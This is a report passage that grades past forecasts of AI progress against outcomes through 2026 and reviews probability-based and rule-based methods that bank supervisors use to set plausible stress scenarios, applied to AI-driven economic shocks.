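### The 2025 survey

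Forecasts made at the end of 2024 did much better on test scores. The survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected answers from 421 people between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025). OpenAI announced o3 partway through, which raised several of the starting scores. The results appear in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*:

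| Benchmark | Best score at the start | After o3 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

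Four of the five outcomes were above the median forecast, though two of them only barely, and the forecast for fixing software was too high. Timing helped the mathematics forecasts somewhat, since respondents who answered after the o3 announcement were predicting a rise from 24 percent rather than from 2. Respondents underestimated progress in cybersecurity by a wide margin. Epoch AI suggests that some didn't extend the existing trend and that others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores that might attract scrutiny.

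These respondents were unusual. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its own newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Those who expected such machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks no better than those who expected them later, so expecting fast progress may not explain the group's good result.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65 percent for model autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. If the questions were independent, the median forecasts imply a 12 percent chance of that outcome, which is unremarkable for a single survey. The 30 percent forecast was the furthest off. Many respondents doubted that AI could invent truly new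 threats, and they were probably right. But the rating could also rise if AI gave meaningful help to people with only basic training, and they were wrong not to expect that.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Results from autumn 2026 provide a test on much harder mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize for each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, and mathematicians solved only one in the next 25 years. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that on November 20 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of a third, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how closely the number of primes up to any point follows a simple estimate. He had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude, and independent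 mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, collected between August 18 and September 15, 2025. The experts' median forecast was 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040.

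The experts' explanations are more useful than the medians. Some who gave low odds argued that the problems needed a creativity that AI then lacked, or pointed out that models solved less than 10 percent of FrontierMath's hardest problems. A year later, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of them. Other low forecasts rested on the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. The proofs don't refute that argument, because it concerns when a prize can be awarded. The 10 percent forecast therefore understates what some of the experts thought AI could do.

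Respondents who gave high odds often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. The problem was Navier–Stokes, and a rival solved it about two months after that deadline. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Institute had said that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. On this question the head of DeepMind, who had a commercial interest in AI, was much closer than the institute's president, which fits Todd's finding about company leaders.

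Forecasts on public sites were also too late. In a snapshot from around November 2025, 61 forecasters on isinlor's (2020) Metaculus question *Next millenium prize problem solved by AI* expected the next Millennium solution in September 2031, with a middle range of October 2028 to February 2036. OpenAI's solution came two years before the start of that range. A stricter Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), had a median of December 2035 in an earlier snapshot. It requires the AI to work independently and the solution to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge worked with Claude and published computer code, so his proof does not resolve that question.

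Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was about 2035 just before the announcement of the proof and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. He cautions that many participants rarely update their entries, so an up-to-date forecast would have been earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. One warning sign was that AI had already proved a weaker version of the hypothesis that carries most of its consequences for number theory. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that someone at dinner the night before the announcement asked whether a full proof was still several years away. Aaronson answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

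AI systems can make the same mistake. In an example from Mowshowitz, Claude gave a 0.05 percent chance of a proof within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. Claude later identified its largest error as failing to consider that someone might be asking because the proof already existed. A planning team should likewise treat an odd question from a well-informed person as evidence about unreleased models.

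### Adoption, money and public attention

Public predictions about AI's effect on work have often been too bold. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), on the website AI Forecast Ledger, covers 11 prominent predictions and had settled five of them by September 2026. Only one, gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. The four that failed were that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, that it would write 90 percent of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

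Those four misses are not directly comparable with the underestimates on benchmarks, because a list of predicted events can record an overestimate, when an event fails to happen in time, but not an event that nobody predicted. For example, the Ledger counts no miss against anyone for failing to foresee the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The site also picks the most prominent predictions, which tend to be the boldest. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own forecasts, has a larger list with the same limitation. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Without a stated probability for each forecast, no one can tell whether a one-third failure rate reflects overconfidence or reasonable risk-taking.

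Driverless cars show why adoption can lag behind ability. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He expects driverless cars to spread almost everywhere eventually, but companies must first expand city by city and meet each new set of regulations. This is an explanation, not a scored forecast, but it fits the laboratory trial, where the constraint was the people using the AI rather than the AI's ability.

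Forecasters did underestimate revenue. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, but even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion, more than $11 billion below the outcome.

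The same respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6 percent did. Outcomes other than AI ability do not all lag expectations, however. The difference may depend on how much else has to change. Companies can buy access to a model within minutes, so revenue can grow as fast as demand. Replacing radiologists or running driverless taxis also requires changes from hospitals, regulators and equipment, and the climate technologies that disappointed forecasters in 2024 needed a lot of physical infrastructure. With so few cases this is only a conjecture, but it is more useful to scenario writers than a general rule that people underestimate AI.

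Revenue is also a poor measure of economic effect. It shows what customers pay for AI, which may be more or less than what they gain, so a forecaster can underestimate revenue and overestimate productivity in the same year.

### Whether forecasters have corrected

If forecasters have learned from their misses, their past errors are a poor guide to how accurate their current forecasts are. Steinhardt's second round and the 2025 survey suggest that some have learned, but the evidence from 2026 is less encouraging.

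In April and May 2026, LEAP asked experts and superforecasters to predict the longest METR time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year, at 80 percent reliability instead of 50. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. That was only 18 minutes below the experts' median forecast for the end of the year, which was over seven months away.

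The panel's longer forecast looks even slower. The median expert gave even odds of AI reaching an eight-hour horizon by 2030. Eight hours is 2.4 doublings from 1.5 hours. If the horizon at 80 percent reliability grows as fast as the one at 50 percent, those doublings would take 17 months even at METR's old pace of one every seven months, and AI would reach eight hours in September 2027. The superforecasters' median of 2028 was much closer to that date. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but a planner who used their median as a neutral baseline would have built that slowdown into the scenario without noticing.

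The LEAP panel has raised its forecast of AI's impact by 2040, though. Members rate that impact on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The larger increase came from the superforecasters, who had underestimated AI progress the most in the 2022 tournament.

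Individual forecasters who follow AI closely have also had trouble keeping up with its progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions made in mid-January. By early March, the prediction for METR's time horizon already seemed clearly too conservative. A prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal also seemed to have failed, but the outcome was more ambiguous on closer inspection.

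Forecasters can also overcorrect. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, traders on real-money markets raised their estimate of the chance that someone would settle the P versus NP problem before 2028 from 5 percent to more than 50 percent. The problem is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Mowshowitz thinks the old estimate was too low and the new one an overreaction. A designer who revises a scenario in the week after a surprise should expect forecasts to be less reliable than usual, and possibly too high.

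### How much independent evidence there is

A better language model raises scores in mathematics, reading and coding at once, so the results of many of these questions are correlated. Counting every question separately therefore makes the evidence of underestimation look stronger than it is.

Suppose that a survey asks ten questions and that the forecasters are unbiased, so each outcome has an even chance of coming in above the median. If the questions are independent, the chance that at least nine come in high is

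(10 + 1) ÷ 1,024 = 0.011,

or about 1 percent. Anyone who saw that result would have good grounds to suspect a bias. Now suppose that five of the questions are about mathematics and five about coding, and that the outcomes within each group always come in high or low together. The chance that all ten come in high is then 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent. The same ten misses have gone from strong evidence to almost none.

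Real questions fall between these extremes. If every pair of questions has the same correlation r, a standard formula gives the number of independent questions that would be as informative as n correlated ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r).

Ten questions with a correlation of 0.5 between them are equivalent to about 1.8 independent questions, and a hundred are equivalent to just under 2. Adding another mathematics benchmark to a survey full of them therefore hardly improves the test, but adding a question on a different subject can improve it a lot.

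If the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a joint chance of 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about one in 32,000. If the outcomes were as closely linked as those probabilities allow, the joint chance would be that of the least likely outcome, 2.3 percent, or about one in 43. For the experts, the same two figures are about one in 500 and one in 12. The superforecasters look overconfident on either assumption, but whether the experts do depends almost entirely on how independent one assumes the outcomes to be.

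The choice of questions also makes the forecasting record harder to interpret. Researchers build benchmarks that current models fail, and organisers choose the ones they expect to move. A score of 7 percent can rise by 93 points but fall by only 7, so nearly every large error on a new benchmark will be an underestimate, even if the forecasters' medians are sound. Steinhardt's contest included a benchmark on altered images, where progress was slow. Neither the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament nor the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey included a similar one. If organisers had kept asking about that benchmark, the record might look more balanced.

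Grouping the forecasts of AI's abilities by subject gives a rough count that allows for some of this. Outcomes were above the median forecast for exams and contest problems, video recognition, virology troubleshooting and research mathematics, and below it for altered images. The time horizon had almost reached the median by May, and the 2025 survey was too mixed to count. Counting the time horizon as high makes five of six. If forecasters were unbiased, at least five of six would be high about 11 percent of the time. Treating contest and research mathematics as one subject makes the count four of five, and at least four would be high about 19 percent of the time.

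There is modest evidence that forecasters' medians for AI's abilities have been too low, and stronger evidence that their ranges have been too narrow, because several outcomes were far out in the tail. Unbiased forecasters will be too low on half of their questions, but they should almost never give 2.3 percent to something that happens within three years, or set a 95th percentile that AI passes a year early. A designer therefore has better grounds for extending the upper end of an expert range than for raising its median. The laboratory trial is a reason to extend the range for what AI can do, but not automatically for the harm that follows.

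## Measuring plausibility with probability distributions

A forecaster's range covers one quantity at a time, but a stress scenario changes several at once, and the combination can be far-fetched even when each value is ordinary. Financial researchers can measure how unusual a combination is if they have enough historical data to estimate how the quantities normally move together.

### Searching for the worst plausible case

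Most designers pick their scenarios by hand. For example, they assume that output falls by 3 percent and estimate what a bank would lose. In *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009) warn that a scenario chosen this way may be too implausible for managers to act on, and that designers may miss a far more harmful one that is just as plausible. The paper proposes a systematic search instead.

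1. The analyst lists the risk factors that drive the value of the bank's loans, such as output, interest rates and exchange rates. Historical data supply each factor's average, its standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) and its correlations with the others.
2. The analyst measures how far any scenario lies from the average, using the Mahalanobis distance:

   distance(r) = √[(r − μ)ᵀ Cov⁻¹ (r − μ)]

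Here r is the list of values in the scenario, μ is the list of averages, and Cov is the covariance matrix, a table showing how much each factor varies and how each pair varies together.
3. The analyst chooses a limit k and treats every scenario at a distance of k or less as plausible.
4. A computer searches that region for the scenario with the greatest expected loss.

With one factor, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several factors, a combination that follows their usual correlations is closer to the average than one that goes against them.

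Breuer and colleagues tried the search on loan portfolios, some in euros and others in Swiss francs, each made up of 100 loans of 10,000 euros. A 3 percent fall in output lay at a distance of 5.42. It reduced the bank's expected profit on franc loans to the riskier borrowers only slightly, from about 16,000 euros to 15,950. At the same distance, the search found a scenario in which the bank would expect to lose 98,101 euros on those loans, more than the 80,000 euros of capital that regulations required for them. The main danger was a rise in the franc, which makes franc debts harder for people who earn euros to repay.

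The choice of k can change the kind of scenario as well as its size. For the same loans, the worst case at k = 2 was a weaker franc, and the bank still made 15,400 euros. At k = 4, the worst case was a stronger franc, and the bank lost 26,084 euros. A designer who had stopped at k = 2 would have prepared for a weaker franc and missed the loss from a stronger one.

### Why the limit is a distance

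Earlier researchers defined the plausible region as one that contains a fixed share of the probability, such as 95 percent. Breuer and colleagues rejected this because the result depends on how many factors the analyst uses. In their example, two risk managers study the same portfolio of bonds in ten foreign currencies. One divides the range of bond maturities into seven groups and has 150 risk factors, while the other uses fifteen groups and has 310. Both choose a 95 percent region, yet the manager with 310 factors calculates a maximum loss 1.4 times as high as the other's.

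This happens because the region has to reach further to hold 95 percent of the outcomes when there are more factors. If the factors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the edge lies at a distance of 13.4 with 150 factors and 18.8 with 310, which is 1.4 times as far. If both managers fix the distance instead, adding factors that do not affect the portfolio leaves the maximum loss unchanged.

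The drawback is that k no longer corresponds to a fixed probability. With two normally distributed factors, 98.9 percent of outcomes lie within a distance of 3 from the average, but with 150 factors almost none do, because a typical outcome is about 12 away. A committee that wants to know how likely a scenario is will need a separate estimate.

Designers usually specify only a few factors and must then decide what happens to the rest. Breuer and colleagues show that the most plausible choice is to give each remaining factor its expected value given the stressed factors, rather than its latest value or its average. If output falls sharply, for example, unemployment should rise by as much as it usually has when output fell that far.

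### A recession and an AI boom

Two factors are enough to show what this means for AI. The following numbers are an illustration, not estimates. Suppose that output growth and the change in unemployment have a correlation of −0.5, so that unemployment tends to fall when output grows quickly. If x and y are their distances from average in standard deviations, the formula becomes

distance = √[(x² + x × y + y²) ÷ 0.75].

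| Scenario | Output growth (x) | Change in unemployment (y) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in output, unemployment at its expected value | −2 | +1 | 2.00 |
| Recession with heavier job losses | −2 | +2 | 2.31 |
| AI boom with job losses | +2 | +2 | 4.00 |

With k = 3, the plausible region includes the recession with heavier job losses but excludes the AI boom, even though the individual moves are equally large in both. The AI boom is excluded only because strong growth and rising unemployment have rarely occurred together, but one would expect that combination if AI replaced workers on a large scale.

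Raising k to 4 would admit the AI boom, but it would also admit a recession in which both factors move by 3.5 standard deviations. If that recession would cost the bank more, the search will return it and leave the AI boom unexamined. A slump that begins when AI disappoints investors falls within the boundary much more easily, because falling share prices and rising unemployment have often occurred together. A designer who relies on historical distance will therefore tend to prepare for AI failing commercially and overlook the risks of its success.

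### Starting from severity

Mokinski (2017), in *A severity function approach to scenario selection*, a discussion paper from Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, approaches the search from the other side. The designer writes a severity function s, a formula that scores how harmful any scenario would be, and sets a hurdle α. With α = 0.99, the scenario must be more severe than 99 percent of the outcomes that a forecasting model predicts. Among the scenarios that just meet the hurdle, the designer takes the one with the highest probability density f:

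choose the scenario Y that maximises f(Y), subject to Pr[s(outcome) < s(Y)] = α.

If the severity score is a weighted sum of the factors and the forecasts follow a normal distribution, this gives the same answer as the worst-case search. A hurdle of 0.99 then corresponds to a distance of 2.33.

Suppose a designer who worries only about job losses gives unemployment all the weight in the severity function of the two-factor illustration. The resulting scenario has unemployment 2.33 standard deviations above average and output growth 1.16 below. This is again a recession, because past job losses mostly came with recessions. To get a scenario in which growth and unemployment rise equally, the designer would have to weight them equally, as if growth itself were harmful.

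Mokinski's own application to German banks also needed a correction. The severity function gave most weight to a flat yield curve (little difference between short-term and long-term interest rates), which narrows banks' lending margins, and less to high interest rates and low output. The resulting scenario had the interest rates Mokinski wanted, but output in 2017 was 0.8 percent above the baseline and unemployment was below it, so borrowers would have had little trouble repaying. Mokinski therefore required output to be 6 percent below the baseline after two years and ran the search again.

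An AI scenario designer could do something similar by requiring strong growth and rising unemployment, then letting the model supply the other variables. But the model would derive interest rates and share prices from historical relationships, and the scenario breaks at least one of those relationships.

### Comparing scenarios with history and forecasts

Central-bank researchers also use distributions to check scenarios after writing them. In the European Central Bank's 2025 framework, Figueres and colleagues combine several such checks. The simplest is a severity score adapted from Durdu, Edge and Schwindt (2017), in *Measuring the Severity of Stress-Test Scenarios*. In that original American version, 0 stands for an average mild recession and 100 for the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009. A 0.6 percent fall in output scores 0 and a 4.2 percent fall scores 100, so

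output score = 100 × (percentage fall − 0.6) ÷ 3.6.

Durdu and colleagues score the rise in unemployment and its peak level the same way, then average the three results. The European version covers more variables, and one variant weights each variable by how strongly it affects banks' capital.

If an AI boom raised unemployment by as much as the Great Recession did, and to the same peak, but output never fell, the two unemployment scores would each be 100 and the output score would be −17, for an average of 61. This average is a reasonable first measure of severity, although Durdu and colleagues warn against relying on it alone, partly because it doesn't account for how long the damage lasts. It can't be used to test plausibility here because it scores each variable separately and so doesn't measure how unusual the combination is.

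Staff at the US Federal Reserve do check combinations of variables. Afanasyeva, Bassett and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Empirical Regularities in Variable Comovement in Stress Test Scenarios*, compared the average Fed scenario with the 2007–2009 crisis and with a statistical model of data from 1971 to 2019. In the model, a large jump in companies' borrowing costs raises unemployment by about 4 percentage points, to a peak of 10.3 percent, almost the same as in the average scenario. Commercial property prices match less closely, falling by about 20 percent in the model and about 35 percent in the scenario. The comparison works well for recessions, but it is designed to test scenarios against past data, so an AI boom with job losses would fail it.

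#### The divergence metric

The European framework's divergence metric measures how far researchers must shift a forecasting model's random shocks to turn the baseline into the adverse scenario. Figueres and colleagues fit a model of eight variables, including output, unemployment, interest rates and share prices, to each euro area country. They express the required shift as the bias of a coin. A value of 0.5 means a fair coin and no shift, while a value near 1 means that the shocks have to come from a very different distribution. The formula is

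metric = ½ × [1 + √(1 − e^(−2z ÷ N))],

where z is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and N is the number of shocks. Eight variables over 12 quarters give 96 shocks. If the shift changes only the averages of the shocks and not their spread, the metric can be converted into a more familiar unit:

| EU-wide adverse scenario | Divergence metric | Equivalent shift in each of the 96 shocks |
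|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.81 | 0.7 standard deviations |
| 2023 | about 0.93 | 1.2 standard deviations |
| 2025 | about 0.90 | 1.0 standard deviation |

A single shock of 10 standard deviations, with all the others unchanged, would also give a value of 0.90. The metric therefore doesn't distinguish three years of persistent adverse shocks from one extreme shock, and a capability jump is much more like the single shock.

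Figueres and colleagues regard 0.8 as a sensible lower bound for a severe but plausible scenario. They give no upper bound, so the metric does not show where plausibility ends. They also read a high value as a sign of severity, which is reasonable when the scenario is worse than the forecast. But an AI boom could have a very high value and still be good for banks.

#### Growth-at-risk

Growth-at-risk measures how weak output might be, given current financial conditions. Analysts usually report a low percentile of the forecast. If the 5th percentile is −3 percent, they expect growth below that only one time in twenty. For the European scenarios, Figueres and colleagues built an index of financial stress from 13 indicators and calculated its path in each scenario. They used data from 2000 to 2024 to estimate the 5th, 10th and 20th percentiles of output at those levels of stress.

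By this measure the 2025 scenario was more severe than the 2023 one, the opposite of the divergence metric's ranking. The 2023 scenario started when financial stress was already high, which made a deep recession less surprising. Accounting for starting conditions is also useful for AI, because a large capability jump is more plausible when there are signs that research is speeding up. But growth-at-risk measures only low output, so it would not capture job losses during an AI boom.

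### When there is too little history

The record of AI progress is too short to support most of these methods. The six record scores on the Epoch index from November 2025 to November 2026 came an average of 27 days ahead of the trend, if we take the middle of the range for Fable 5.2. Their standard deviation was 34 days. A limit of three standard deviations above the average would put the plausibility boundary at a jump of about 128 days. But with only six observations, the 95 percent confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from 21 to 83 days, even if the jumps are independent and normally distributed. The boundary could therefore lie anywhere from 90 to 275 days. The links from a jump to unemployment or bank losses are even harder to estimate, because there is no series of past cases from which to calculate the correlations.

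#### Asking experts for the distribution

Berkowitz (1999) objected in *A Coherent Framework for Stress-Testing* that analysts who run stress scenarios outside their main risk model never assign probabilities to them, which leaves managers with no guide to how much the results matter. Experts could provide some guidance by estimating rough probabilities for the scenarios.

In the two-factor illustration, raising the correlation between growth and unemployment from −0.5 to −0.11 or higher brings the AI boom within a distance of 3. An expert who expects AI to weaken the link between growth and jobs could easily choose such a figure, and nobody could check it. With ten factors, the experts would need to supply 45 correlations.

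A better approach is probably to estimate how likely the old relationship is to break. Suppose experts see a 10 percent chance that the correlation becomes +0.5. The chance that growth and unemployment are both at least two standard deviations above average is about 3 in a million under the old correlation and about 4 in a thousand under the new one. The combined chance is about 4 in ten thousand. When the committee presents this result, it should say that it comes almost entirely from the experts' 10 percent judgement and hardly at all from decades of economic data. Since forecasters' ranges for AI have been too narrow, the committee should also try probabilities well above and below 10 percent.

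#### Allowing for fat tails

Another reply is that the normal distribution makes extreme events look too rare. If output followed one, the 3 percent fall that Breuer and colleagues placed 5.42 standard deviations from average would happen about once in 30 million years. Yet American output fell by 4.2 percent in the recession that ended a few months before their paper appeared. But their method does not require a normal distribution, and Figueres and colleagues already use a distribution with fatter tails, which gives extreme outcomes a higher probability.

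In the two-factor illustration, the chance of an outcome at a distance of 4 or more is about 1 in 3,000 with a normal distribution. With a common fat-tailed alternative (a Student distribution with four degrees of freedom), it is 1 in 81, which many planners would take seriously. Under both distributions, the AI boom is at a distance of 4 and the recession at 2.31. Fatter tails of this kind make all very distant scenarios more likely without changing which combinations are distant, so they help account for the size of a shock but not its novelty.

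#### Searching over many distributions

Instead of trusting one distribution, an analyst can look for the worst case among many. Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Systematic stress tests with entropic plausibility constraints*, treat a scenario as a whole distribution of outcomes, not a single one. Summer and Breuer (2019), in *Systematic and Systemic Stress Tests*, give a reason that applies well to AI: in a crisis, the distribution of the risk factors itself changes. The analyst starts with a distribution P₀ estimated from history and considers every alternative Q whose relative entropy from P₀ is at most k. The result is

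worst expected loss = the maximum of E_Q[loss] over all Q with D(Q‖P₀) ≤ k,

where E_Q is the average under Q and D is the relative entropy. The limit k is now in units of relative entropy, so it isn't comparable with a Mahalanobis distance.

In the two-factor illustration, changing the correlation from −0.5 to +0.5 requires a relative entropy of 0.67. Moving the average outcome to a mild recession, with output growth one standard deviation lower and the change in unemployment one standard deviation higher, requires the same amount. Any set of distributions wide enough to include that recession therefore also includes an economy where higher growth tends to accompany job losses. In that economy, the AI boom lies at a distance of only 2.31.

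This makes the approach more promising for AI than either fatter tails or a larger k. Still, the search will find the changed correlation only if the loss formula makes growth combined with job losses especially costly, so the designer has to understand how an AI boom would hurt the bank before the search can show how large the losses could be. If the loss is a simple weighted sum of the two factors and P₀ is normal, the worst distribution keeps the old correlation and only shifts the averages.

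The method has two further limits. Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, acknowledge that k "has to be chosen by hand", so the plausibility boundary remains a judgement. They also discuss the objection that relative entropy is infinite for any distribution that gives a positive probability to something P₀ treats as impossible, so no value of k will bring such a distribution into the set. They do not consider this a serious obstacle in practice, since an analyst can add distributions close to those already in the set.

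The obstacle is more serious for AI. A risk model whose factors are output, interest rates and share prices cannot represent criminals using a stolen AI model to shut down a payment network. Someone has to think of that event and add it to the risk model before any search can find it.

Historical distributions are most useful for AI scenarios once the designer has chosen the initial shock by other means. If the scenario begins with a 40 percent fall in the shares of AI companies, past market crashes provide evidence on what usually happens next to borrowing costs and employment, and the rule for filling in unstressed factors applies. If the scenario begins with AI doing the work of a large share of office staff, the designer has to argue for each later effect separately, including whether interest rates would rise because of growth or fall because of lower employment.

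## How bank supervisors set severity by rule and judgement

The Federal Reserve has considered choosing its stress scenarios by probability, but it prefers to base them on past recessions. *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), its proposal for reforming its annual test of large banks, explains why. A probability method would require a cut-off, such as the worst 5 percent or 1 percent of outcomes, which officials found difficult to choose. The result would also depend on the forecasting model. A scenario based on past recessions is easier to explain and is certain to contain a recession of the intended depth.

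Under this "recession approach", officials first choose a path for unemployment and then choose paths for the other variables that fit it. For the main variables, they follow published ranges called guides. The lower end of a range generally represents the least stress that people would find credible, and the upper end "the most severe plausible realizations of the variable". Each guide therefore sets a plausibility boundary for one variable.

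### The guides and the 2026 scenario

The table compares four of the guides with the severely adverse scenario in the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* and with the crisis of 2007 to 2009.

| Variable | Guide | 2026 scenario | 2007–2009 crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Rises 3 to 5 points, and to at least 10% | Rises 5.5 points to 10% | Peaked at 10% |
| House prices | Fall at least 25% relative to income, or to the 2012 low if that is further | Fall 30% | Fell more than 40% relative to income |
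| Commercial property prices | Fall 30% to 45% | Fall 39% | Fell 39% |
| Share prices | Fall 40% to 60%, depending on the past year's change | Fall 58% | Fell 48% |

Unemployment was 4.5 percent when the 2026 scenario began. A rise of 3 to 5 points would have brought it to only 7.5 to 9.5 percent, so the 10 percent minimum determined the peak. The minimum does so whenever unemployment starts below 5 percent, and the shock then grows as the economy improves. From 3.5 percent, unemployment would have to rise 6.5 points. The Fed wants a larger shock in good times because banks often take more risk when their losses are low.

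House prices need different treatment because they do not fall in every recession. In Texas in the 1980s, and in New England and California in the early 1990s, they fell only moderately but dropped steeply relative to incomes. A regional banking crisis followed each time. The guide therefore sets the ratio of house prices to income per person. The minimum fall in this ratio is 25 percent, the average fall in three national housing slumps.

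The guide for shares is a formula:

fall in share prices = 50% + ½ × the previous year's rise,

with the adjustment limited to 10 percentage points in either direction. Shares rose 16 percent in the year before the 2026 scenario, so the formula gives 50 + 8 = 58 percent. If enthusiasm for AI pushes up the stock market, the guide makes the hypothetical crash deeper, and nobody has to argue that an AI crash is plausible. The effect stops once shares have risen by 20 percent in a year, however, because the limit then applies. The guide also looks back only one year, although shares had risen 41 percent over two. Officials can use a longer period if they think recent price moves are out of line with fundamentals.

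Where the guides left room for judgement in 2026, officials mostly chose values near the upper third of the range. The scenario begins with a sudden drop in investors' appetite for risk, and the Fed does not specify the cause. Output falls by 4.6 percent, and the interest rate on three-month government debt drops from 3.7 percent to 0.1 percent. Wolak (2026), in *Fed annual stress test finds banks resilient in severe recession scenario*, reports that the 32 banks would have lost $708 billion and that all would have stayed above their minimum capital levels.

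The Fed accepts that one scenario cannot cover every danger. It argues that a sufficiently severe recession will leave banks with enough capital to survive other plausible events that cause losses of similar size. This argument is good when an AI shock damages banks through familiar channels, such as a collapse in AI shares followed by a recession. It is weaker if AI destroys well-paid office jobs while growth and interest rates rise, because the losses could then fall on loans that a normal recession leaves mostly intact. It also does not cover a cyberattack that shuts down a payment network, because capital cannot restart the network.

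### Room for new risks

The Federal Reserve acknowledges a drawback of basing scenarios on history, quoting the economist Til Schuermann's remark that a historical scenario "does not test for anything new". Officials can therefore add "salient risks", meaning features of the current economy or financial markets that endanger banks more than usual. Under the 2025 proposal, they would have to publish an assessment of any such risk and their reasons for departing from the usual severity, so that the public could comment.

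The Fed has departed from its usual pattern before. From 2023 to 2025 it made house prices reach their low point earlier than in previous scenarios, because it thought housing was very overvalued. In 2017 and 2018, after several strong years for commercial property, it made those prices fall further and sooner. In both cases officials made a familiar shock harsher. An AI boom with job losses would be harder to add, because the Fed derives output, inflation and short-term interest rates from the path of unemployment, using a model in which higher unemployment means lower output. Officials would have to override that model to show output and unemployment rising together.

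### Past crises as anchors in Britain and Europe

The Bank of England also uses past crises to judge severity, but it is more willing to change how the variables move together. In its 2025 test of the largest British banks, output falls by 5 percent, house prices fall by 28 percent and unemployment rises to 8.5 percent, about the level it reached in 2011 after the financial crisis. The scenario is about as deep as that crisis, but its cause is a global supply shock that pushes up inflation. The Bank's main interest rate rises to 8 percent in the scenario, whereas the Bank cut it to 0.5 percent in the financial crisis.

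The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, writes the adverse scenario for the EU-wide bank stress tests. It starts from the threats it considers most serious, and economists then use historical data to set the size of the shocks. In the 2025 scenario, worsening geopolitical tensions disrupt trade and energy supplies, and EU output falls by 6.3 percent over three years. In 2009, the worst year of the financial crisis, output fell by a little over 4 percent.

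Both approaches probably suit AI better than the American one, because they base the depth of the damage on history and the story on current threats. But they still need a past crisis that did the same kind of damage. Supervisors have plenty of evidence on how far house prices can fall, but little on how long criminals with a much better AI model could keep a national payment system offline.

### The reasonable worst case

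The British government plans for a much wider range of emergencies, including pandemics, power cuts and terrorist attacks. It plans for the reasonable worst case, which is the worst version of a risk left after officials discount highly unlikely variations. The National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, describes such a scenario for each risk and scores its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5.

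In the 2023 edition, the lowest likelihood score covers anything below 0.2 percent over the assessment period, which is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for deliberate attacks. A chance of 0.2 percent over five years is about 1 in 2,500 a year. The government therefore includes some very improbable emergencies and removes only the extreme versions of each one. A committee setting AI scenarios might make the same distinction by planning for the theft of a powerful model but discounting the version in which the thieves attack every bank on the same day.

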